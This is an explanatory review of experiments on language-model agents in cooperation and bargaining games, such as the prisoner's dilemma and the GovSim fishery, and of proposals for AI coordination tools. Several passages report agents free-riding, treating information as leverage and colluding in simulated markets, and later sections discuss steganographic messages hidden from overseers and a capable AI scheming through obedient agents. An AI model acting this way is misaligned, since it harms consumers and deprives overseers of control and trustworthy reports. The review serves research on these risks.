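# What experiments show about language-model agents in cooperation and negotiation

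## The games, the agents and what is measured

Since 2022, researchers have had language-model agents play games of cooperation and bargaining to find out whether the agents can reach agreements and keep them. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and lets it act in steps. At each step it chooses a move, sends a message or uses a software tool, then takes in the result before acting again. Most of the games come from experimental economics, where people have played them for decades, so researchers can compare an agent's choices with those a perfectly selfish player would make and those people actually make.

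The results matter because companies have begun to let agents buy and bargain on people's behalf, and those agents will interact with one another. They also matter because of a larger hope that AI could serve as a coordination tool, a system that people rely on to find, make, monitor or keep agreements among themselves.

### How a text game runs

The experimenter turns the game into a written prompt. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 38 games on 25 models this way. Each prompt contains the rules, with the payoffs in words and the number of rounds, followed by a history of every earlier round and a request for the next choice. After the model replies, a program extracts the choice and calculates the points, and the next prompt includes that round in its history. Neither player's prompt contains the other's current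 move, so moves stay private until both have chosen. If a game allows players to talk, their messages also go into the history.

The wording of a game can affect how models play it. Affonso labels the options with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, and changes them from trial to trial. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four openly downloadable models from 2024 play fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, described below, and asked only for the name of a move. The three larger models cooperated in every round when the moves were named Cooperate and Defect. When the moves were named Circle and Square, their cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%, though the incentives were the same. Some apparent cooperativeness may therefore be a response to the name of the move.

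The goal in the prompt also matters. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructs every agent to maximise its own points, so an agent that defects is following its instructions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid instructions that push agents towards either cooperation or greed, so its results are better evidence of how a model behaves by default.

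A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so experimenters repeat each game, though often only a few times. Piatti and colleagues ran each of three scenarios five times per model. With only fifteen runs per model, a single run changes the model's overall score by almost 7 percentage points.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The scores below are from Tewolde and colleagues, with player A's points first.

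| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Game theorists call such a move dominant. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who each reason correctly about their own score get 1 each, although both would prefer 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. People still cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to the meta-analysis that Affonso uses as a human baseline.

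Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns $2/(1-\delta)$ points on average. Defecting at once earns 3, then 1 in each later round, for an average total of $3+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation earns at least as much once $\delta$ reaches one half, and Tewolde and colleagues set it at 0.8. In Affonso's games, the players know in advance which round is last. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in that round, so has none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A cooperation rate from a game with a known end is therefore not comparable with one from an open-ended game, even if the payoffs match.

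The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Players pay into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies it, and everyone receives an equal share whether or not they paid. The payoffs in *CoopEval*'s three-player version match a game in which each player starts with one unit and the pot is multiplied by 1.5. Each unit paid in therefore returns half a unit to every player, including the one who paid it. Each player ends with 1.5 units if all three pay and 1 if nobody does. If only one player holds back, that player ends with 2 and the two contributors end with 1 each.

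### The fishery

In a shared-resource game, players harvest from a common stock that regrows unless they overuse it. Piatti and colleagues built a platform called GovSim around three such stocks. One is a fishery, where five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every fisher privately chooses a catch. The game carries out all five catches at once and makes them public, and the fishers can then talk freely. The remaining fish double by the end of the month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

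Because the stock doubles each month, the group can take half of it every month indefinitely without shrinking it. From a full lake of 100 tons, that is 50 tons, or 10 each, and the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each fisher takes 12 tons instead, the first month's catch is 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the fishers want 60 tons but find only 40, and they empty the lake. By then each has caught 32 tons. Emptying the lake in the first month would have given each of them 20 tons, compared with 120 over twelve months at the sustainable rate.

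So greed is ruinous for the group, but one fisher can still gain from it. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80 by the next month. The group must leave 50 of those to refill the lake, so it can catch only 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy fisher catches 26 tons instead of the 20 he would have caught with restraint. The other four catch 16 each, and the group's total is 10 tons lower.

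A GovSim run lasts twelve months and is scored on several measures. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end. Efficiency compares the total catch with the most that the sustainable rate would yield. A group that empties the lake at once, as several of the 2024 models did, catches 20 tons per fisher out of a possible 120, an efficiency of 16.7%. Equality measures how evenly the fishers share the catch. A group can score well on one measure and badly on another. Five fishers who each take 2 tons a month would have perfect survival and equality but an efficiency of only 20%.

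### Wanting to cooperate, choosing the same plan, trusting the others

Fishers can empty a lake for several reasons, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which one applied. They may not have cared about sparing the fish. They may all have wanted to spare them but never settled how much each could take. Or they may have agreed on 10 tons each, doubted that the others would keep to it, and caught as much as they could while the fish lasted. They may also simply have misjudged how fast the fish population regrows. Discussions of AI and cooperation often conflate these problems, even though they call for different remedies. Other games can isolate them.

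The prisoner's dilemma isolates the first, since defecting pays even for a player who is certain that the other will cooperate.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) isolates the second with a puzzle. Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without conferring. If they pull the same lever, each gets a point, and otherwise neither gets anything. Their interests are identical, but they can only guess, so they succeed one time in ten. If the reward for one lever is lowered to 0.9 points, the best plan is to pull that lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Two players who see this each get 0.9 points for certain, while guessing among the other nine levers would get them 0.11 on average.

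In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets little or nothing, while hunting hare is safe. Neither has a motive to abandon a partner who is hunting stag, so a player chooses hare only out of doubt about what the other will do. When Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

Affonso offers some evidence that coordination and cooperation are separate traits in language models. Across the 25 models, success in coordination games ranged only from 62% to 85%, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano played against other language models as well as fixed strategies, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as "always defect". This difference in opponents may explain part of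 the gap between the two models, but probably not all of it.

Players who can talk can solve the lever puzzle in one sentence. Talking helps less in the prisoner's dilemma, because players can break a promise without penalty. There, something has to change the payoffs, such as a contract with penalties or the prospect of meeting again. When players doubt the other side, they need evidence of what it is doing or a way to hold it to an agreement.

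### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, copies of one model play each other, while in cross-play, different models do. Self-play is cheaper and simpler to report, but a copy is an unusual partner because it has all the same tendencies as the model it plays.

In the classic demonstration, which predates language-model agents, Hu and colleagues studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must pass hints. Programs that had learned the game by playing with a fixed partner scored 23.97 out of 25 with that partner. They averaged 2.52 with a program from a separate run of the same training method, because each pair had invented its own code for hints. One program gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second".

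Language models may cope better with unfamiliar partners, perhaps because they all learned their conventions from human writing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a first test with Hanabi teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The test covered only one pair of models, in a game where all players want the same result.

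When interests conflict, self-play can be a poor guide to how a model will play against others. The three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated in every round, both with copies of themselves and with one another. The fourth and smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected, and every pairing that included it ended in mutual defection. The larger models were right to defect against a defector, but no one could have predicted this outcome from their perfect self-play scores. Results also differ by opponent in contests such as *Werewolf*, in which a secret minority tries to outlast the villagers. *SocialGym* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, playing the werewolves, won 89% of its games against other models but 37% against itself, presumably because GPT-5-mini was harder to fool as the villagers.

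Tewolde and colleagues point out that games like these have no absolute score, because how well an agent does depends on the population it plays against. They run every match-up and average the results. They then apply replicator dynamics, a calculation in which strategies that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. The rankings from these two methods can differ sharply. In a public goods game with contracts, the small model Qwen3-30B came second of six in an even mix, but second from last once the population had adapted.

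Self-play tests are closer to real use if one company's model ends up representing everybody, while cross-play tests are closer if buyers and sellers choose different suppliers.

### The jobs a coordination tool might do

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes possible products ranging from quick facilitation of meetings to confidential checks on whether a party is honouring a deal. When reading experiments, it helps to distinguish five jobs. In the table, a principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

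| Job | What the system does | Experiments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Gathers views and helps a group see where it agrees | Deliberation among people, with AI support |
| Delegate | Represents one principal | Bargaining tasks, Diplomacy, social dilemmas among agents |
| Mediator | Proposes terms to all sides, or acts for all who hand it their decision | Dilemmas with an added mediator; deliberation with AI-written proposals |
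| Arbitrator | Rules on a dispute about an existing agreement | Hardly any of the games |
| Monitor | Checks whether the parties keep to the terms | Only indirectly, games that reveal every move |

Forethought's overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), puts facilitation and negotiation under coordination, and arbitration and monitoring under assurance. This division roughly follows two of the problems above, because the first two help people agree on a plan and the last two give them reason to trust it.

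Experimenters study delegates the most. A high cooperation rate does not show that a delegate is good. In the table of payoffs, a delegate that cooperates with an opponent certain to defect earns its principal 0, while defecting would earn 1. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) examines how much to hand over to an agent by comparing AI advisors, coaches and delegates in the same kind of multi-party negotiation. *Habermolt* (2026) distinguishes agents that only simulate a human discussion, whose consensus commits nobody, from delegates that speak for actual people, who can inspect and correct what their delegate said.

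Tests of facilitators and mediators often rely on judgement instead of points. For example, *ProMediate* (2025) grades an AI mediator from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether it draws attention to misunderstandings before they escalate. A mediator could get top grades on such criteria even if nobody keeps to the resulting deal.

The experiments provide the least evidence about arbitrators and monitors because of how the games are designed. GovSim publishes every fisher's exact catch each month, with no effort from the agents, so no fisher can hide a few tons and an arbitrator would have nothing to decide about who took what. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave when accurate monitoring is built into the game.

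## Four views of what the experiments show

Researchers who agree on what happened in these games still disagree about what to conclude. Some expect AI to make agreements much easier to reach and keep, and think better models and software will fix today's failures. Others suspect that more capable agents will cooperate less. Advocates of institutional design think the rules around the agents matter more than the agents' own character. Sceptics doubt that text games measure cooperation at all. A researcher can hold more than one of these views.

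### AI will make agreement cheaper

The optimists start from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke does £100 of harm a year to a neighbour, and a filter would cost the factory £60 a year. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter, because that is cheaper than paying the neighbour £100 to put up with the smoke. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can offer it £80 to fit the filter, and both come out £20 ahead. The factory fits the filter either way, and the law affects only who pays. In the second case, the two must find each other, agree on a price and make sure the filter stays on. Economists call the cost of doing this a transaction cost. If it exceeds the £40 the filter saves, there is no deal and the smoke continues. If the same harm falls on a hundred neighbours at £1 each, they must also organise a collection,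 and each would rather the others paid.

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Each person would have an agent that knew their preferences in detail and could deal with millions of other agents. For example, if a child on a street has asthma, the council today can either close the street to delivery trucks or leave it open, because nobody will haggle over each trip. The family's agent could instead quote a price for driving a diesel truck past the house, and the delivery firm's agent would pay it or take another route, whichever cost less. A neighbour in labour would pass free on the way to hospital. To make sure the firm pays, Krier suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part.

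Deals that need many signatures are harder. If a developer must buy the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price if the developer accepts. Krier argues that homeowners then gain nothing by exaggerating, because it leaves their payment unchanged and might prevent the deal. That is true for most members, but not obviously for the one with the highest figure. Suppose nine homeowners would accept £20,000 and a tenth would accept no less than £50,000. The developer must pay each of them £50,000 for all ten to agree to a common price, so the tenth owner sets the price and can raise it by exaggerating, at some risk of losing the sale.

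Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems in economics, a mediator cannot make honesty the best policy in every case without giving up many good deals. Krier also proposes two remedies that require someone with the power to collect payments: penalising habitual exaggeration, for instance by taxing owners on the value they claim, and making any group that vetoes a project compensate the people the veto harms.

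Krier does not expect bargaining to replace government. Agents cannot settle whether residents start with a right to quiet or their neighbours with a right to make noise, and the answer affects who ends up richer. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute at a low price just because the farmer needs cash now. Krier leaves these initial rights to existing law and democratic politics, proposes publicly funded agents for people who cannot afford their own, and relies on courts to enforce contracts. Bargains with the government itself are harder to enforce because no outside authority can make it keep its promises, a problem Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Krier proposes automated auditing and public records, which would discourage the government from breaking promises but would not prevent it. Nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen, so preventing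 catastrophe remains the state's job.

Krier worries less about whether agents will be loyal, because he expects users in a competitive market to abandon agents that serve them badly. This assumes that users can tell when an agent is serving them badly.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give the economists' version, with more doubts. They expect people to adopt agents first in markets where they already pay intermediaries or use matching platforms, such as housing and job search. An agent's time costs little, so it can run many negotiations in parallel and start them far in advance, for example by bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for summer 2027.

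Agents could also make it practical to use some market designs that economists have long admired but that are seldom used. One is deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching, say, workers with employers. Each worker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. But everyone has to rank many options, which few people have the patience to do. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could work out the ranking from a description in ordinary language.

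The agent still has to know what its principal wants. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the local schools. The buyer may not be able to put them all into words, and the agent may misread the ones the buyer does mention. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect delegation to spread sooner where preferences are simple. Who supplies the agent also matters. A shopping site that lends customers an agent can give it better data than an outside agent would get, but the site can also have its agent steer customers towards whatever it wants to sell.

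Easier transactions can even make a market work worse. If applying for a job takes almost no effort, applicants' agents can flood employers with tailored applications, and a careful letter stops being a sign of real interest. This is a social dilemma, because each applicant gains by sending more applications but all of them lose when everyone does. Sellers may also respond to shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would push sellers towards a single price, but it mostly didn't. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question.

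Forethought is more specific about what is feasible now. It describes six tools, roughly in order of how achievable they are with present technology.

| Tool | What it would do | Main obstacles, in Forethought's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview the members of a group, map where they agree and propose next steps | No fundamental ones, but it must beat simpler methods and withstand users who lie or try to manipulate the AI |
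| Automated negotiation | Let delegates bargain through a neutral mediator that keeps each side's secrets | Security is too weak for high stakes, and a delegate may please its principal in the short term instead of serving them |
| Arbitration | Rule on disputes cheaply, with the option of appeal to humans | AI handles conflicting evidence about real events poorly, and both the parties and the courts would have to trust its neutrality |
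| Background networking | Search continually for people worth introducing to one another | Open data invites surveillance, while secrecy shelters criminals |
| Structured transparency | Check institutions' public statements against their internal records | False alarms damage reputations, institutions may doctor their records, and wider access may need new laws |
| Confidential verification | Audit one party on another's behalf without revealing its secrets | It needs very high reliability, even against an organisation that fakes its data |

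The order seems to depend more on what happens when the AI is wrong or someone tries to fool it than on how clever it must be. People can reject a facilitator's bad summary, but if an auditor accepts forged records, one side keeps trusting a deal that the other has already broken. The ranking is awkward for Forethought's own argument, because one of its main reasons for urgency is that competing AI developers may need to agree to be cautious. Such an agreement would probably depend on confidential verification, which comes last. Forethought also expects businesses to pay for facilitation and negotiation tools, but thinks verification will need money from philanthropists and governments.

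ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, already has a programme of nearly £50 million that aims to build trust between agents. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind the programme, borrows Krier's example of the delivery truck and adds that nobody today would draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution. It emphasises cryptography and secure hardware, which could support promises that people cannot make credibly now. For example, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted your financial history after deciding on your loan. Agents could also inspect one another's code and simulate how a counterpart would behave before agreeing to anything.

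ARIA separates three requirements. Agents must know what their principals want, be capable enough for the task, and be able to deal with parties whose aims conflict with theirs. The programme concentrates on interactions between agents, where ARIA believes it can make progress even with "stupid" agents and "misaligned" ones, whose aims differ from those of the people they are meant to serve. That is plausible for enforcement, since a sound proof of deletion is valid even if the agent supplying it is stupid or misaligned. It is less plausible for bargaining, because an agent that has misunderstood its principal will bind that person to the wrong deal.

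ARIA also plans public contests in which agents get one score for completing their task and another for following security rules, such as not leaking private data. Some teams will enter only to make other agents break those rules. Few of the games described so far include such an opponent.

### More capable agents may cooperate less

Making bargaining easier is of little use if the bargainers break their promises, and a better reasoner may be quicker to see when breaking them is to its advantage. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a weaker model may cooperate because people often praise cooperation in writing, or because it never works through the payoffs. A model that reasons at length is more likely to see that defection is the dominant move. If so, some of the apparent goodwill of earlier models came from poor reasoning and will disappear as models improve.

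*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) concludes that cooperation does not come naturally with greater capability. In its public goods games, reasoning models often free-rode, while conventional models were better at sustaining cooperation. Free-riding raises a player's own payoff in those games, so an optimist could answer that the reasoning models simply played well. That answer is harder to apply to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where agents could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still treated information as leverage and wrote that one item would make "a great bargaining chip", although the task involved no market.

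Two things complicate this evidence. A model's written reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of producing it, as *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* acknowledges. A group can also do badly without any selfishness. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever wrote about withholding or leverage, but it still got poor results because it was bad at the task.

How often a model defects seems to depend on how its company trained it as well as on how capable it is. Affonso found that all 25 models came close to rational play in other games, but that in the prisoner's dilemma Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and Google's 8% to 57%. Differences in opponents may account for some of this gap, but if capability alone drove defection, models of similar ability should cooperate at similar rates.

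The pessimists' argument also has a limit, because the prospect of further rounds can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player. Everyone would expect capable, selfish agents to defect when it benefits them, so the worrying claim is that they keep defecting when cooperation would benefit them more.

### The rules matter more than the model's character

If payoffs drive behaviour, designers can change the payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues start from the resources that agents already share, such as computing power, databases and open-source code, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. These resources can fail in the same way as the fishery. Developers mostly align models (train them to behave as people intend) by working on how each one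 responds to humans. A group of models that each behave well by that standard can still exhaust what they share.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the "model-in-institution", meaning models together with the rules they operate under. Besides the model and the task, an experimenter would vary the kind of resource, the make-up of the group, who enforces the rules, and how the group recovers after someone breaks them. They concentrate on sanctions but do not call for more punishment. A fine supports cooperation only if the members understand it, accept it as legitimate and proportionate, and can reverse it when it is wrong. For example, a monitoring program might misread a catch and fine the wrong fisher. If that fisher cannot tell what the fine was for, or cannot get it reversed, it may retaliate, and others may punish it for that.

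*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further in doubting that training is enough. It argues that the standard method, training a model towards the kind of answers people rate highly, may have limited effect once the model acts as an agent, and that designers should align the whole system of roles, incentives and accountability. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, makes this idea practical by asking which additions to a game let self-interested agents reach outcomes that benefit all of them. *CoopEval* was a first attempt to compare such additions. Marro, in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, describes an ARIA-funded project on whether agents that distrust one another can design and negotiate their own contracts.

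This approach is attractive because no one has to make a model kind, or know whether it is. But someone has to set up the institution and enforce it. A program can enforce every contract perfectly and for free in a laboratory game, but enforcement elsewhere costs money, and agents that profit from the lack of rules may refuse to adopt any. Choosing the rules also involves value judgements. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the outcome of an agent economy as a design choice, and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that humans must keep legitimate authority over what a group of agents is for and which risks it may take.

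Krier's scheme also depends on institutions, such as escrow, bargaining clubs and courts. Krier and advocates of institutional design disagree mostly about how these institutions arise. Krier expects many of them to form voluntarily once bargaining takes little effort, while the advocates think people need to build and test them deliberately.

### The games measure prompts and memory

Sceptics question the assumption behind the other three views, that the games are evidence about cooperation. Discussions of the prisoner's dilemma are common in the text on which developers train language models. A model that cooperates may be repeating what those discussions usually recommend, without weighing the payoffs in the prompt. If so, its behaviour in that game would be weak evidence of how it would act in a dispute that no textbook covers.

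Results also change a lot with details of the set-up that should matter little, such as the names of the moves in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, answering without written reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see eighty, while three other models almost always cooperated regardless of the length. An experimenter who tested GPT-OSS-20B with only one length of history could have concluded that it was highly cooperative or that it was mostly selfish, depending on the length chosen. The sceptics argue that neither conclusion would be about the model itself, and that trends drawn from a handful of such results give little support to optimists or pessimists.

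This objection is powerful, especially against general claims about what a model is like. It is weaker against experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed, for instance by adding a contract to the same game in the same words. Even there, another prompt could give a different result, so the most trustworthy findings are those that recur across several games, models and wordings. Commercial agents also work from a prompt and a history of some length, so their users need to know if either changes how the agents behave.

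### Collusion, and whether to trust the tools

If agreements become as easy to make as the optimists expect, some will be ones that the rest of society would want to prevent. Two shops that keep their prices high together are cooperating in the game theorist's sense, but they harm their customers. A high cooperation rate is therefore good news only if the cooperation doesn't harm anyone else. A companion paper to the governance framework above, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), studies language-model agents that collude in simulated markets where sellers choose how much to produce. It proposes explicit outside rules, with enforcement, to stop them.

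Forethought warns that companies could use coordination tools to collude against the public, and that a small group could use them to plot a coup. People might also become more selfish if automated enforcement replaced the social ties that now reward decency. Forethought worries most about confidential tools, because a channel that lets rivals check compliance with a treaty without exposing their secrets could also hide a cartel.

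Forethought still favours building some of these tools, for three reasons. The benefits could be very large, and include helping everyone else organise against cartels and plotters. Someone will probably build the tools anyway, perhaps with less care. And some uses, such as facilitation in the open, leave little room for abuse.

How much the benefits matter depends on who gets the tools first. Small groups with clear interests already organise more easily than the general public, so the public may have the most to gain. But Forethought also expects that wealthy organisations may benefit earlier, since some of these tools could be expensive to run. The fact that someone will build them anyway is a good reason to design them carefully, but it does not show that the result will be good. The case for open facilitation is the most convincing of the three and also the narrowest, because it does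 not cover confidential verification. Forethought considers the overall balance an open question.

ARIA describes a similar risk, that agents skilled in cryptography might form cartels against humans. Yet its list of things agents can do that people cannot includes steganographic communication, which hides a message's true nature from overseers.

Critics also ask whether the tools would be safe. A system that negotiates, arbitrates and monitors for large numbers of people, and knows what each of them wants, would give great power to anyone who could manipulate it, or to the AI itself if it had aims of its own. Defenders reply that many of these tools could run on models not much stronger than those already in use, which they consider too weak to scheme effectively. They see outside manipulation as the more pressing danger.

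That reply becomes weaker as models improve. The tools would also be most valuable when AI is advancing fastest, which is when people have most reason to distrust the strongest models. Defenders think a tool built on an older, more trusted model might still be good enough then. They also suggest running older models alongside newer ones and investigating any discrepancies. Critics answer that this could create a new weakness, because a powerful model with bad aims may find it easier to work through many simple, obedient agents than through people.

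Honest delegates could have trouble gaining users. If a delegate cannot lie but a human negotiator can exaggerate or back out, the first people to rely on delegates may get worse deals. But a delegate can keep its principal's secrets without lying. It could also build a reputation over far more deals than any one person makes, and others might offer better terms to a negotiator they can believe.

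### Where the views part

Experiments can at least partly answer the questions that divide these camps.

1. Do better models keep a shared resource alive? If lack of ability was the main obstacle, newer models should succeed at the fishery where many of those from 2024 failed.
2. Does stronger reasoning make agents less cooperative? The pessimists' case is much stronger if it does so even when cooperation would pay.
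3. Do contracts, mediators and self-made rules produce cooperation? It is not enough for selfish agents to obey rules that an experimenter imposes, if they would refuse to adopt them.
4. Do agreements hold when nobody enforces them? In the board game Diplomacy, players can promise anything and break any promise.
5. Do agents bargain well for the people they represent? Krier's proposal needs delegates that are both competent and loyal, and users who notice when they are not.
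6. Does one agent per person work as well as one agent for all? Krier and ARIA both prefer a world of many agents to a single central system, and that choice may have a cost.
7. Do AI mediators help people agree? Forethought considers facilitation the most achievable tool, so this is where success should appear first.
8. How far do the results carry outside the laboratory, and how soon could people rely on such tools? Even a consistent laboratory result may fail to hold when the stakes are real, monitoring is imperfect and some of the other parties are trying to cheat.

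## Whether better models keep a shared resource alive

Newer models keep the basic fishery going much more often than older ones did. In GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), 16 of 80 fishery runs lasted the full twelve months. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), eight newer models succeeded in 29 of 40 runs of a slightly harsher version. However, the 2024 figure includes many small models, and the two best models of that year already kept the fishery going in every run. Newer models also still fail when experimenters change who holds power or what the prompt tells agents about one another, even though the arithmetic is just as easy.

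### The 2024 experiment

Piatti and colleagues ran groups of five copies of one model in three settings with the same arithmetic: the fishery, a pasture where shepherds chose how many flocks to graze, and a river where factory owners chose how many pallets of widgets to make, with each pallet polluting 1% of the water. The fishery prompt asked each agent to maximise its long-run income and included a worked example in which the fishers took 30 tons out of 90 and the lake refilled. Agents also kept notes from earlier months.

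Half of the models emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run. About two-thirds did the same to the pasture and the river. Only five models kept the resource alive for a full run in any setting.

| Model (2024) | Fishery, runs that lasted | Pasture | River | Survival rate over all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
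| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

GPT-4o's overall rate of 53.3% combines a perfect record in the fishery with a poor one elsewhere. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only the fish, whereas shepherds must track both sheep and grass. This explanation fits the results for the OpenAI models but not for Claude 3 Opus, which did better in the pasture than in the fishery.

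Even in the fishery, GPT-4o agents stayed far below the sustainable limit, catching an average of 71 tons each out of a possible 120. GPT-4-turbo agents averaged 109 tons.

### Silence, a hint and a greedy newcomer

To find out why some groups succeeded, Piatti and colleagues first removed the monthly discussion, using the four models with the highest survival rates. The share of harvests above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points. Groups collapsed roughly a month sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo still kept the fishery going for all twelve months, but GPT-4o's survival time in the river scenario fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. Discussion couldn't have saved the worst models' fisheries, because those models emptied the lake in the first harvest, which comes before the first discussion.

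The second test uses universalization, an idea from moral philosophy that means asking "What if everybody did that?" before acting. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this sentence, groups lasted four months longer on average. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents, which had failed in the first month of every fishery run, now lasted to the end of all five.

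The added sentence contains the sustainable limit as well as a moral question, so an agent that reads it no longer has to work out how much the group can safely take. The improvement may come from moral reasoning or from being given the number. The experiment can't separate the two because it didn't ask the question without giving the number.

In the third test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after they had spent three months settling into a pattern. It was prompted to want only to make money, to break rules to do so and not to care if the fish ran out. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% (eight of fifteen runs) to 33.3% (five of fifteen). The five surviving groups were all in the fishery, as no pasture or river group survived. In one successful run, the newcomer harvested heavily at first, then cut back after the others argued for restraint.

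A difference of three runs is weak evidence that newcomers destroy cooperation in general. The difference between settings is more informative, since GPT-4o could keep the resource alive with a greedy member only in the one setting it already managed reliably. The prompt for the original four agents was also changed to say that they cared about their village, which may have helped them.

### Knowing the limit and choosing it

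Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they could not foresee how their harvests would affect the group over time. Their main evidence is a set of four quizzes of 150 problems each. In one, the model had to predict next month's stock if everyone took a given amount. In two others, it had to find the largest harvest that would keep the stock from shrinking, and only one of these included the hint that everyone takes the same amount. In the last, it had to state how much it would take.

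Models with better scores lasted longer. Scores on predicting next month's stock accounted for 69% of the variation in survival time, and scores on finding the limit without the hint accounted for 82%. Scores on the question about how much the model would take accounted for the most, at 92%, but that question is nearly the same as the first move of the game, so they were almost certain to predict survival.

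Some individual scores fit the diagnosis badly. Given the hint, Llama-3-70B found the sustainable number of flocks 97% of the time, but when asked how many it would graze, it never chose a sustainable number. It exhausted the pasture in the first month of every run, with or without the universalization sentence in its memory. Claude 3 Opus always found the limit for the river when given the hint, but it chose a sustainable amount only 10% of the time and lost the river in the first month of every run.

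So these models could do the calculation when asked. When choosing a harvest, they may not have done it, they may have predicted that the others would take too much, or they may have favored a larger harvest for themselves. The quizzes cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first is a failure of foresight.

### Repeating the fishery with other models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, running each three times, and the same models passed and failed as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted twelve months in every run. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model they added, did too, with an almost perfect catch. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, lasted one month.

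GPT-4o-mini is the strongest single example supporting the original diagnosis. Each of its agents caught exactly 20 tons in the first month, which is what a fisher would get by dividing all the fish in the lake by five and forgetting that half must stay. When the sustainable limit was in their memory, the agents caught exactly that amount every month in every run. But two small Llama-2 models emptied the lake immediately even when given the limit.

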